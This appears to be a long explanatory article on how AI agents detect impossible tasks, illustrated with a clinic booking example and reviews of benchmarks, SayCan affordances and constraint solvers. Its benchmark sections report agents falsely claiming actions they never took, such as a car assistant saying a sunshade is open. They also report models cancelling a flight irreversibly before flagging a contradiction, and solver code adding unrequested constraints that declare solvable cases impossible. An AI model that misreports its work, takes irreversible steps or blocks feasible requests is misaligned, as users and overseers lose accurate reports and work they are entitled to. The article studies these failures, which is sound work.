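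An agent that trusts its tools assumes, without saying so, that the only possible obstacles are those the software lists. When it receives confirmation of an appointment, it reports that the patient will see the doctor, although the confirmation means only that the software found none of the listed obstacles.

The agent can always check one more thing, but every check takes time. How much it should check depends on the effort involved and the harm an error would do. Asking about the electricity supply before every booking would be absurd, but a message asking whether Dr Osei is in on Tuesday afternoon takes a minute of somebody's time and may save a patient from losing half a day crossing the city for nothing.

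Unlike older planning programs, which can't account for an obstacle outside the list they work from, a language model might well check whether the patient can get to the clinic. But the car wash experiments showed that models identify such conditions unreliably and sometimes invent them, so a clinic can't count on this.

### Impossible tasks in a world with known rules

An agent should at least notice the listed obstacles before it looks for unlisted ones. In the example, the agent can tell from the calendar alone that the exact request is impossible. Several groups have tested whether agents recognize such cases.

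The test by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues is the strictest, because software checks every action against explicit rules. They wrote 50 tasks in five small worlds, including the hospital, a set of computer servers and a delivery network. Ten had no solution. In one, the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city. The models read the rules and the situation in plain English and never saw the PDDL behind them.

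Each model worked both offline and online. Offline, it wrote a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. Online, it acted as an agent with seven tools that only provide information, one that carries out an action and one that ends the task. Trying an action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the attempt, because such an action could be dangerous in a real hospital. The instructions warned the agent about this and advised it to check the current state when unsure.

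| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on solvable tasks | 31 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Unsolvable tasks recognized, all attempts | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

Every model did worse online than offline, even though four calls to the information tools would have given the agents everything the offline models had. They could then have written the whole plan and carried it out step by step. Agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the attempts in which they took any action, they never checked it. About two-thirds of attempts at solvable tasks ended because the agent tried an action whose preconditions were not met.

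The lack of checking can't fully explain the gap, because the offline models couldn't check anything either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think a more likely cause is that agents commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan. They also added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each action in advance, but the number of violations barely changed. The critic read the same history as the agent and had no tools, so it couldn't detect a wrong belief about the state.

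The models recognized only 8.9% of the impossible cases overall, but they declared a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts. Of the 22 impossible cases they recognized offline, 13 came from a single task in which a robot could never pick up a ball. About nine in ten of the online failures on impossible tasks ended with an action that broke a precondition.

These figures are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none of which reasons at length before answering. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods being tested were designed for such models. They also ran each combination only once per task.

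The broad weakness was already known. ACPBench (2024) had tested models separately on whether an action is applicable, what state it leads to and whether a state is reachable. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognized only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking puzzles.

Recognizing an impossible task can also be hard, because a model has to rule out every possible sequence of actions, whereas it needs only one that works to show that a task is possible. The appointment is a much easier case because the agent has only three free slots to rule out.

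### Missing tools and missing buttons

Many real requests are impossible simply because the agent lacks a tool or a piece of information. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated voice assistant for cars. The assistant has 58 tools for things like navigation and climate control and must follow 19 rules. A language model plays the driver.

The researchers created 90 impossible tasks by taking tasks that worked and removing something essential, either a whole tool, one of a tool's inputs or part of the information a tool returns. If the driver asks for a route to Paris and the route tool is gone, the assistant passes by admitting that it can't find one. Each model attempted every task three times.

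| Model | Average over single runs | All three runs correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 48% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 31% | 45% |

The Claude Opus 4.6 scores come from the later leaderboard on the benchmark's website, which lists slightly more tasks than the paper. That model was the most consistent on ordinary tasks, solving 80% of them in all three runs against 66% for GPT-5, but it was evidently not as good at recognizing requests it couldn't complete.

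GPT-5 failed at least one of three runs on 40% of the tasks, but its failure rate for a single run was 26%. Kirmayr and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write on the website that the best model hallucinates 40% of the time. The simulated driver also caused some of the failures. When the researchers inspected five runs of GPT-5, they found eight impossible tasks that the model would have passed every time if the driver had made no mistakes.

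In about 40% of the GPT-4.1 failures that Kirmayr and colleagues analyzed, the model reported doing something it had no means of doing. In about 70% of GPT-5's failures, the model did not mention that a step was missing, such as a weather check that the rules require before the sunroof opens. A driver would have trouble noticing the omission, because the part of the request they care about appears to have worked.

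In one example on the website, a driver asks the assistant to open the sunroof halfway, and to open the sunshade beneath it if necessary. The rules allow the sunroof to open only if the shade is open, but the researchers have removed the tool that moves the shade. The assistant checks and finds that the shade is closed, but it opens the sunroof anyway and falsely tells the driver that the shade is now fully open. According to the rules, the car would block this operation, but the simulator accepts the call. The rule is in the assistant's instructions, but the simulator does not enforce it.

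Agents that use web pages have the same problem when a button or field doesn't exist, for example when someone asks an agent to fill in a field that the form doesn't have. For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected such moments from agents working in simulated websites, offices and operating systems. They saved the instruction, the history and what was on the screen just before each decision, then gave this snapshot to different models and asked for the next action. This removes much of the luck from the comparison, since every model faces the same situation.

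Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorted the responses. It labeled a response faithful if the agent recognized and reported the problem, and hallucinated if the agent acted on something that wasn't there. Responses in between, such as continuing to search for the field without success, counted as incomplete.

When the environment couldn't satisfy the goal, GPT-4o hallucinated in 59% of snapshots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 41%. Of the benchmark's seven situations, this was the one where 10 of the 13 models did worst. Typically the model acted as if a button it needed existed and tried to click it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for conversation is partly responsible, because it rewards a model for filling gaps with something plausible.

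The rates don't measure how often agents do this in everyday use, because the researchers picked moments that invite the error. The scoring was also rough, with o4-mini agreeing with human judges on 76% of a sample of 160 responses. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Which obstacles newer agents notice

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests newer models and compares several kinds of obstacle. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the second task is identical to the first except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing tool or a contradiction between two records. The agent must complete the first task and hold back on the second by refusing or asking a question. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

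Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59% of the tasks they should not have completed.

Results depended heavily on the obstacle. When the agent lacked a necessary tool, models got an average of 67% of pairs right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97%. The average was 33% when the user's requirements contradicted each other and 28% when two sources of information did. This may be because a missing tool is easier to detect. The agent has a complete list of its tools, so it can correctly make the closed-world assumption that anything not on the list is unavailable. To notice a contradiction, it has to compare two facts that each look fine alone.

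The Osei request probably falls between these cases. The calendar shows that the slot is taken, but the agent still has to recognize that the request can't be met as the patient made it, even though the software will accept a similar booking.

Agents can also fail when they already have the relevant fact. Liu and colleagues looked at failures where the obstacle appeared only after the agent had started using tools. In 74% of them, the obstacle was already in a tool's result and the agent carried on regardless, so more lookups wouldn't have helped.

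Some of the worst results came from taking actions in the wrong order. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In planning terms, cancelling deletes the fact that a reservation exists, and later actions may be unable to restore it. An agent that moves appointments runs the same risk if it gives up a patient's old slot before securing a new one.

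### Building the rules into the tools

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude from their results that the software should enforce a rule if an agent can read it, see that it applies and still break it. They recommend a validator that blocks inapplicable actions before they run. Kirmayr and colleagues likewise note that production systems would typically check safety-critical actions with a separate layer of rules.

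Someone has to write those checks, and a large domain may need hundreds. Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, describe a way to generate them. They start from an ontology, a formal description of a domain that states what kinds of things exist, how they can relate and what each must have. Their domain is chemistry, and the agent's job is to read research papers and enter the experiments in a database. The method works like this:

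1. A language model reads the ontology and writes a function for each thing the agent may need to do, such as creating a temperature entry or linking a chemical to a step.
2. It turns the ontology's formal statements into checks inside those functions. These are hard constraints, such as the type of value a field accepts or which things a relation may connect.
3. It turns the ontology's plain-language comments into instructions for the agent. These soft constraints cover matters like naming, and they guide the agent without binding it.
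4. The system offers the functions to a second agent as tools. They are its only way to change the database.
5. That agent reads a paper and calls the tools. If a call breaks a hard constraint, the tool makes no entry and returns an error that explains why.
6. The agent corrects the call, or goes back to the paper for whatever was missing, and tries again.

For example, the tool that creates a temperature checks the number and the unit before adding anything. If the unit is invalid, the tool reports the problem while the agent is still working from the paper.

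The researchers tested the system on 30 papers about metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-shaped molecules. Of the items it recorded, 84% matched what human annotators had found, and it captured 81% of the items the annotators had listed. Everything it recorded about the chemicals in a reaction was correct, but it missed 42% of that information.

When they switched off the feedback, the system recorded fewer complete laboratory steps, and more of its steps had missing or inconsistent numbers or placeholder values. This suggests that a refusal can help agents repair their work. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left that question open because a violation ended their trials. But switching off the feedback disabled the checks as well as the explanations, so the result doesn't show whether a refusal without a reason would work as well as one with a reason. The evidence also comes from one ontology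 and one collection of papers.

A clinic could apply the method to the Lind booking. Suppose it requires appointments to be with the doctor the patient named, unless the patient has agreed to someone else. The booking tool would then require the requested doctor and any such agreement as inputs. When the agent tried to book Dr Lind, the tool would reject the booking with a reason, such as "The patient asked for Dr Osei and has not agreed to another doctor." The agent would have to go back to the patient, but the rule would not determine what it should offer.

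This works only if the clinic writes the rule as a hard constraint. If the clinic instead wrote "patients usually prefer the doctor they asked for" as a comment, the agent would receive it as advice, and the tool would accept Dr Lind.

Even a hard constraint doesn't check whether the agent's inputs are true. An agent that reports an open sunshade it never touched could also falsely record that the patient has agreed to Dr Lind, and the booking would go through because the value has the right type. The chemistry results show the same limit. The agent could make entries only through the tools, yet about one in six recorded items didn't match the annotators' version. The clinic can prevent false records of agreement by taking the answer from a source the agent can't write to, such as a button the patient presses.

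The checks can also be wrong. A language model wrote them, and if it misread the ontology, the software would repeat the mistake every time it applied the rule. Zhou and colleagues didn't test what happens when the ontology changes and the system has to regenerate its tools. In a clinic, the ontology would change often, because doctors join, leave and change what they treat.

Compiled rules cover only recorded facts. Nobody recorded the training course, so the tool would still accept a booking with Dr Osei during it.

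## Affordance: scoring what an agent can do in its situation

Rules catch only the obstacles that somebody thought of and recorded. An agent could instead use the results of earlier attempts to estimate how likely an action is to succeed in its current situation. Robotics researchers combined this idea with language models in 2022. They call the possibility of an action an affordance, a term from psychology.

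An affordance is what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. The psychologist James J. Gibson made up the noun in *The Theory of Affordances* to refer to the environment and the animal together. For example, a five-inch cube affords grasping to a human hand, but a ten-inch cube is too big. A knee-high ledge affords sitting, so the right height is lower for a child than for an adult.

On this view, an affordance doesn't depend on what anybody needs. Gibson argued that a postbox always affords mailing to anyone who writes letters in a place with a postal system, whereas earlier psychologists had held that it invites mailing only when someone has a letter to send. Likewise, Dr Lind's free slot affords booking whether or not the patient wants to see Dr Lind. People also misjudge affordances, as when someone walks into a closed glass door. The gap in the calendar during Dr Osei's training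 course can be misjudged in the same way, because it looks bookable but isn't.

### SayCan

A language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner to clean up a spilled drink, even when the robot doesn't have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues built SayCan to prevent this (*Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, 2022). Their robot had one arm, a two-fingered gripper and a set of short skills, each with a text label such as "find a sponge". They proposed 551 skills and used those that worked best at the time.

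SayCan gives each skill two scores. Usefulness, p(ℓ | i), is the language model's probability that the label ℓ is a valid next step for the instruction i. The model doesn't write anything. A program reads off how likely it is to continue with each label on the list. The chance of success, p(c | s, ℓ), is the probability that the robot will complete the skill from its present state s. SayCan picks the skill with the highest product:

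ℓ* = argmax p(c | s, ℓ) · p(ℓ | i)

Multiplying a skill's usefulness by its probability of success makes sense if we assume that the skill makes no progress on the instruction when it fails, and makes progress with a probability equal to its usefulness when it succeeds.

The chance of success comes from a value function. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a value function predicts the reward the program can expect from a given state. Ahn and colleagues set the reward at 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it didn't, so the expected reward is the probability of success. Human raters judged success from videos, and two out of three had to agree. The function gives "pick up the apple" a high score when the camera shows an apple and a low one when the robot is crossing an empty space.

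After the robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, SayCan adds that skill's label to the prompt and scores every skill again. It repeats this until "done" scores highest. For the spilled drink, the robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the user.

The researchers tested the robot on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. The language model was Google's PaLM. Raters judged whether the chosen skills were right for the instruction and, separately, whether the robot completed the task.

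| | Right plan | Task achieved |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Usefulness score only | 67% | not measured |
| Model writes freely, program finds nearest skill | 74% | not measured |

The method in the last row works much like the translation method in the household experiment by Huang and colleagues. Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that affordances nearly double the performance of ungrounded versions, but these figures don't support that. The share of wrong plans did halve, from 33% with usefulness alone to 16%. The comparison covers only planning, so it doesn't show how many more tasks the robot would have finished.

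The success scores helped most when the robot's current situation mattered most. For 11 instructions, the robot started at different stages of a task, such as putting a can on the counter. SayCan planned 7 of these correctly, compared with 2 when it used only the usefulness scores. On 15 instructions that spelled out the action, such as moving the rice chips to the far counter, both versions planned 14 correctly.

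About two-thirds of SayCan's errors came from the language model, which often stopped early on long tasks, and the rest came from the success scores. Replacing PaLM with a weaker model, FLAN, cut the share of correct plans from 84% to 70%. Some correct plans were also too hard for the robot to carry out. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

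### Scoring the request for Dr Osei

Ahn and colleagues suggest that the success score could come from other sources of grounding, including some outside robotics. A calendar is an obvious candidate. Suppose the clinic's agent scores three possible bookings for the patient who asked for Dr Osei on Tuesday at 10:00. The numbers are invented, and the table omits Dr Osei's Thursday slot to keep the example small.

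| Booking | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Osei, Tuesday 10:00 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Dr Lind, Tuesday 10:00 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 |
| Dr Osei, Tuesday 15:00 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.1425 |

The method books Dr Lind. It correctly rules out the taken slot, although the model rated that booking most useful. The other two options are equally likely to succeed, so the usefulness score alone decides between them. The patient gets a different doctor because the model gave Dr Lind 0.25 and the afternoon slot 0.15. The afternoon slot would win only if Dr Lind's chance of success fell below 0.57.

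Usefulness means how likely the booking is as a continuation of the text, so it measures plausibility, the first of the five tests. The chance of success measures whether a booking is executable or, with better data, feasible. Neither number measures whether this patient would accept Dr Lind. The model may have learned that most patients care more about the time than the doctor. Even if that is true, it is not evidence about someone who has seen Dr Osei for ten years.

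The method also chooses the action with the highest product, however low that product is. If the patient had made clear that only Dr Osei at ten would do, the usefulness scores might be 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. The agent would still choose Dr Lind, with a product of about 0.014. A minimum score would prevent this. An additional skill, "ask the patient", might too, but its usefulness score would also come from the language model. With the scores in the table, the agent would ask if that score exceeded 0.20, assuming that asking also works 95% of the time and the other usefulness scores shrink in proportion.

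The agent's scores depend heavily on what the clinic counts as success. An agent that learned from booking confirmations would rate Dr Osei's afternoon slot highly even on the day of the training course, because the software accepts the booking. Unlike a written rule, an agent that learned from whether visits took place might discover that Dr Osei's Tuesday afternoon visits often don't happen, even if nobody recorded why. But a single training course leaves no pattern to learn from. The clinic would also have to wait until each appointment date for a result, whereas SayCan's raters only had to watch a video.

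### What came after SayCan

SayCan's language model received no feedback on whether a skill had succeeded. If "pick up the sponge" was given a high success score but the robot then dropped the sponge, the label still went into the prompt as though the skill had worked. *Inner Monologue* (2022), which built on SayCan, feeds results back to the model as text, which can include whether the last skill succeeded, what is in view and what a person has said. Booking agents such as CareConnect do the same when they read the result of each tool call.

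The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) lists high cost and possible violations of physical constraints among SayCan's weaknesses. The cost shows in the training data, which by the survey's count included 68,000 human demonstrations and 12,000 successful robot runs. Violations are possible because a learned score is an estimate. It makes a bad action less likely to be chosen but, unlike a precondition, doesn't forbid it.

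Newer systems can also decline an instruction, whereas SayCan could only choose another skill or signal that it was done. In *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models*, Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues (2026) have the robot gather visual evidence before it commits to a plan. The system then proceeds, looks further, or stops because the scene can't satisfy the instruction.

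*Grounded World Model* (2026) replaces the success score with a prediction. A model trained on video predicts the result of each candidate movement, and the system picks the movement whose predicted result best matches the instruction. Like SayCan, it treats what will happen and what someone wants as separate questions. Another module proposes the candidate movements, so the system can't choose a good movement if that module doesn't propose it.

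Google DeepMind now builds vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements without a separate list of scored skills. *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, by SayCan co-author Parada (2026), introduced the company's most capable model of this kind in November 2026. The company still has a separate model for higher-level work. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes its uses as understanding video, directing tools and coordinating several robots.

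### Choosing from a list of valid actions

SayCan's language model couldn't propose a vacuum cleaner because it only rated skills on a fixed list. Pangu, the system by Gu and colleagues in which a search program proposes plans and a language model ranks them, extends this to plans with many parts. No program could list every possible query to a database with 3 billion facts, so Pangu builds its queries step by step:

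1. The program starts from something the question names, such as the programming language Java.
2. It lists the short queries about Java that the database can run.
3. The language model scores each query against the question, and the program keeps the best.
4. The program extends those queries by one part and the model scores the results.
5. The search ends when no longer query scores higher than the best one so far.

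A rival system, ArcaneQA, has the model write the query itself, piece by piece, but blocks any piece that would make it invalid. Both systems therefore produce queries that run, and both can use the same small language model, BERT. On a benchmark called GraphQ, Pangu with BERT scored 52.0 and ArcaneQA 34.3, on a measure that combines how correct and how complete the answers are. Gu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Pangu comparing whole plans, whereas one bad early piece can spoil everything ArcaneQA writes afterward. When asked which TV song Neil Diamond had composed, ArcaneQA wrote a valid query for recordings instead.

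Pangu takes about twice as long as ArcaneQA and uses twice the memory, because the model has to score every candidate. In return, designers can delete a dangerous operation from the list before the model sees it, although Gu and colleagues didn't test this. If a clinic used the method, its agent would never invent a slot. But the model could still rank Dr Lind's slot first, because all three free slots in the example are valid.

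Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HaReCAP*, leave the language model out when the choice is obvious. They started from ReCAP, an agent that breaks a task into smaller and smaller subtasks. At the end of this process the agent often spends a whole model call turning "pick up onion1 from board1" into "Pick up onion1 from board1 using robot1". Such calls made up 24% to 46% of the total in successful runs. HaReCAP collects these pairs from successful runs and turns them into rules, replacing each object's number with a placeholder. In the standard setting, a rule may act only if it meets four conditions:

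- The subtask names particular objects.
- The action involves all of them.
- Exactly one action that is currently valid fits the rule.
- The same pairing appeared in at least two successful tasks.

If two rules point to different actions and neither has clearly more support, HaReCAP abstains. When no rule applies, the language model decides as before.

HaReCAP succeeded about as often as ReCAP but used less text. In a simulated kitchen, it solved 76% of one set of tasks and 48% of a harder set that involved waiting, compared with 75% and 46% for ReCAP. On the tasks that both agents solved, it used 15% less text in the first set and 18% less in the harder one. In a simulated household, it used 20% less text, and the two agents' success rates were about 93% and 94%.

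If a clinic adapted the second condition to cover doctors and times, it would also prevent the rules from booking something the patient didn't ask for. Suppose a patient asks for Dr Osei on Tuesday at ten, but no valid booking combines that doctor and time. No rule would fire for Dr Lind or for Dr Osei's other slots. HaReCAP would then pass the case to the language model, which might book Dr Lind anyway. The clinic could keep the condition but refer such cases to the patient instead.

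### Affordances that change or go unstated

An object can lose an affordance while still in plain view, as a microwave does when something else is cooking in it. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynAfford, a benchmark of household tasks in which objects may be occupied, already used or dirty. The instructions omit this information. An agent told to put a cloth in a drawer, for example, must clean the cloth first if it is dirty in order to pass.

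The ADAPT method adds a check to an existing planner. Before the agent uses an object that may be unavailable, a vision-language model compares the current view with two reference pictures, one showing the object when it is usable and one when it is not. If the object looks unusable, a language model chooses a remedy, such as waiting or cleaning. ADAPT keeps the original action pending and resumes it once the obstacle is gone.

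Chen and colleagues added ADAPT to two planners, FILM and CAPEAM. In rooms that weren't in the training data, these were the shares of tasks completed:

| | All objects usable | Some objects unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 0% | 0% |
| FILM | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| FILM with ADAPT | 21.5% | 10.8% |
| CAPEAM | 37.1% | 1.4% |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 38.2% | 3.7% |

SayCan completed no tasks even when every object was usable, so its zeros are little evidence of how it handles changing affordances. CAPEAM's results are better evidence, because it completed over a third of the ordinary tasks but almost none of those with an unavailable object. In one case it found the microwave occupied, lost track of its task and turned back and forth until the attempt ended after 797 steps. With ADAPT, it waited, opened the microwave and finished in 206 steps.

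The researchers also gave CAPEAM a set of simple rules that read the true state of each object from the simulator. In this comparison, CAPEAM completed 6% of tasks on its own, 28% with ADAPT and 46% with the rules. Chen and colleagues conclude that recognizing an object's state is harder than deciding what to do about it. The 18-point gap between ADAPT and the rules supports this conclusion, though more than half the attempts failed even with the true states available. The first two rates are well above CAPEAM's results in the table, so the order of the three methods is more informative than their exact scores.

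ADAPT can also wrongly detect an obstacle. In one ordinary task, cooking a potato, the microwave was partly hidden. The system mistook a dishwasher for the microwave, judged the dishwasher unavailable, waited, and then tried to open it. Without ADAPT, the planner cooked the potato without trouble.

ADAPT's approach of keeping the original aim is appealing for the appointment. An agent that worked this way would treat Dr Osei's slot as occupied and try to get it, perhaps through a waitlist, before considering another doctor. But the agent would also need to know when to stop waiting. Unlike a microwave, which becomes free when the food is done, a slot at ten on Tuesday usually stays taken until it has passed.

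### Can affordances make a language model a world model?

To plan ahead, a program needs a world model, which predicts what its actions will do. Given a state s and an action o, the model assigns a probability P(s′ | s, o) to each possible next state s′. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that a language model works better as a partial world model, which makes predictions only for the actions that a situation affords.

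They define an affordance through an intent, the course of events an action is supposed to produce. A state affords an action if the intended and actual results differ by no more than a tolerance ζ:

d(P_intended, P_actual) ≤ ζ

A state affords an action if the robot can complete the action from that state. For example, "pick up the block" succeeds when the robot's hand is next to the block, but fails when the hand is across the room because the gripper closes without reaching the block.

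Khetarpal and colleagues then prove that any sufficiently competent agent must have a partial world model. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite number of steps.
- At least one state affords two or more actions.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- On tasks of up to n steps, its chance of success rarely falls more than ζ below the best possible.
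- Falling short on one task doesn't make it more likely to fall short on another.

If these hold, someone who studied the agent's choices could work out its predictions for the afforded actions. The typical error of those predictions would be

φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)))

With ζ at 0.1, the error is about 0.11 for an agent that can handle 25-step tasks and 0.055 for one that can handle 100-step tasks. So an agent can't succeed reliably at long tasks without accurate predictions about the actions it relies on.

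The result doesn't show that any particular language model has such predictions. It starts from an agent that already plans well, but the agents in the simulated hospital did not plan well. A clinic also violates the first assumption, because no sequence of actions can bring back a Tuesday morning that has passed.

A second proof concerns how long a search takes. Suppose only one sequence of L actions solves a task. A program that tries sequences at random from n possible actions needs n^L attempts on average, and one that considers only k afforded actions needs k^L. With five steps, 20 possible actions and 4 afforded ones, the average falls from 3.2 million attempts to 1,024. This assumes that k is much smaller than n and that the short list contains every action the task requires. If one is missing, the program never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore keep a small probability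 of trying actions that aren't on the list and adjust it automatically. The search then takes at most e(2L + 3) times as long as it would with the best fixed probability, or about 35 times as long for five steps.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to move colored blocks close together. A language model listed the afforded actions and predicted their results, and a search program tried out up to four imagined sequences. With three blocks, the robot finished in five steps on average. When the language model had to predict the results of all actions, the robot never finished within the ten-step limit. Limiting predictions to the listed actions didn't reduce the number of calls to the language model, which was 43, compared with 40 for all actions. With a perfect list of affordances, the robot needed two steps and the program about 16 calls.

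The partial model also earned higher scores with five and seven blocks, but each result averages only four runs, and with seven blocks the scores varied widely. In a separate test, the search failed badly when the list of affordances was wrong, even though it had a perfect simulator to predict results. The researchers had described in the prompt what makes an action possible, for example that a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it. The simulator also rated each arrangement for the search program, so the program never had to infer what people wanted.

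## Constraints: stating the rules and checking a whole schedule

Several bookings can each be valid and still make a bad schedule, because patients compete for the same doctors and times. Suppose Dr Osei and Dr Lind both have openings at 9:00 and 10:00 on Wednesday. Patient A will only see Dr Osei, patient B can only come at 10:00, and patient C has no requirements. An agent that handles requests as they arrive might book C with Dr Osei at 9:00 and then B with Dr Osei at 10:00. The software accepts both bookings, but A can no longer see Dr Osei. Booking C with Dr Lind at 9:00 instead would have left a suitable slot for all three patients.

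To avoid this, an agent has to choose the appointments together, subject to constraints. A hard constraint is a rule the schedule must follow, such as not giving two patients the same slot. A soft constraint is a preference the schedule may violate with a penalty, such as a patient's favorite time of day.

### A schedule as variables, domains and constraints

The variables are the choices to make, and each variable's domain is the set of options for it. Here the variables are the slots that the three patients get: x_A, x_B and x_C. With O for Dr Osei and L for Dr Lind, each has the same domain:

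{O9, O10, L9, L10}

The hard constraints are:

x_A, x_B and x_C are all different

x_A ∈ {O9, O10}

x_B ∈ {O10, L10}

There are 4³ = 64 ways to give each patient a slot, and six of them satisfy all three constraints. To choose among the six, the clinic can add soft constraints. Suppose A and C would both like to come at 10:00, and the clinic gives C's wish twice the weight because C lives far away:

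cost = 1 · [A comes at 9:00] + 2 · [C comes at 9:00]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. B takes one of the two 10:00 slots, so A and C can't both come at 10:00. The lowest possible cost is 1, with A seeing Dr Osei at 9:00 and C coming at 10:00. C could see either doctor, so two schedules tie at this cost.

A solver is a program that searches for a valid assignment, or for the best one under a stated objective. It can avoid trying all 64 combinations by dropping the nine o'clock slots from B's domain immediately and abandoning any partial schedule that already breaks a rule. Given enough time, it can also prove that no valid schedule exists. But the only information it has about the clinic is in the variables, domains and constraints.

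A language model can write the schedule itself, translate the request into constraints for a solver, or submit a proposed schedule to a checking program and revise it if the program finds an error.

### The model writes the schedule

The simplest approach is to have the model write the schedule directly, since nobody has to formalize anything. But the model then has to interpret the rules and search for a solution in one step. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) notes that this makes an invalid schedule hard to diagnose. The model may have misread a rule, or it may have understood them all and failed to find a schedule that fits.

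Models used to struggle even with small calendars. In *NATURAL PLAN*, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 1,000 problems that involved finding a meeting time for two to seven people. The prompt listed everyone's existing meetings, and an added requirement, such as choosing the earliest free time, was meant to leave only one right answer. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved 48.9% of the problems.

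Newer models do much better on these problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 83% for GPT-5.4 and 93% for Gemini 3 Flash, and considers the benchmark saturated. The scores are approximate because they come from 50 problems, repeated three times, with another language model judging the answers. Still, a good model can now usually find a free half hour in a few calendars.

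Larger schedules are harder. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 problems from established research collections, including factory schedules, project plans, nurse rosters and university timetables. One program turned each problem into English, and another program checked whether the model's schedule obeyed every hard constraint. The models could not use tools and had to output only the finished schedule.

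GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule for 56% of the problems and Gemini 3 Flash for 30%. The average across all models was 15%. Results varied greatly with the type of problem, even for the best model. GPT-5.5 solved 98% of the job-shop problems, in which jobs pass through machines in a fixed order, but only 22% of the project plans in which each task can be done in just one way. The models date from April 2026 or earlier. The researchers ran them at default settings, so longer reasoning might have improved the scores.

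The wording of a problem also affected the results. On a subset of 470 problems, GPT-5.5 solved 84% in a plain version but 62% when Sharma and Sharma changed the names, phrasing and order of the rules, without changing which schedules were valid. For five of the weaker models, reordering the rules alone changed how many rules they broke by more than would be expected from chance. A clinic's patients don't state their requirements in a standard order, so a test that uses only one wording could overestimate how well an agent will do.

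A single extra rule can have a large effect too. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one sentence to each of a set of problems about stacking blocks or finding a coin in a house. One sentence required the agent to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. Such additions often halved the share of correct plans, and the performance of even the strongest model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, fell by around 30%. Some of the drop may come from the problems becoming harder, since an extra rule can lengthen the shortest plan or rule out every plan. The tasks also involve sequences of moves, so the size of the drop may be different for appointments.

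The models that Huang and colleagues asked to translate the problem for a solver had the same trouble. On problems with 50 blocks, translation initially did better than direct planning, but adding the extra sentence cut the scores of the DeepSeek models that had been doing well by more than half.

### The model translates and a solver searches

A model can translate a request into code that defines the variables, domains and constraints, and a solver then searches for a schedule that satisfies the constraints. The model does not have to search, but the schedule depends on whether it translated the request correctly.

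Suppose a model translates the Wednesday problem and leaves out the line x_A ∈ {O9, O10}. The solver may then book patient A at 9:00 with Dr Lind, who is the wrong doctor. The code runs without an error, and no better schedule exists for the problem the solver received. The lowest cost is still 1, so the result looks as good as before.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), which examines solver code written by language models, reports that the models often encode most of a problem's constraints but miss some when the description is long. They also add constraints that nobody asked for. In one example, GPT-5.3-Codex banned a class of connections that the problem allowed, so the solver declared every instance that needed such a connection unsolvable. A clinic's agent with this fault would tell patients that no appointment exists when one does. *OptArgus* (2026) lists further errors, such as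 reversing an inequality, encoding the order of tasks wrongly and leaving out constraints that the description only implies.

Error messages can't reveal most of these problems. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), sending a solver's error messages back to the model helps only with coding errors, which make up 21% to 31% of failures. The survey also cites a result on one set of composite problems, where DeepSeek-V3.2's code led to a feasible solution 91.1% of the time but represented the problem correctly only 0.5% of the time.

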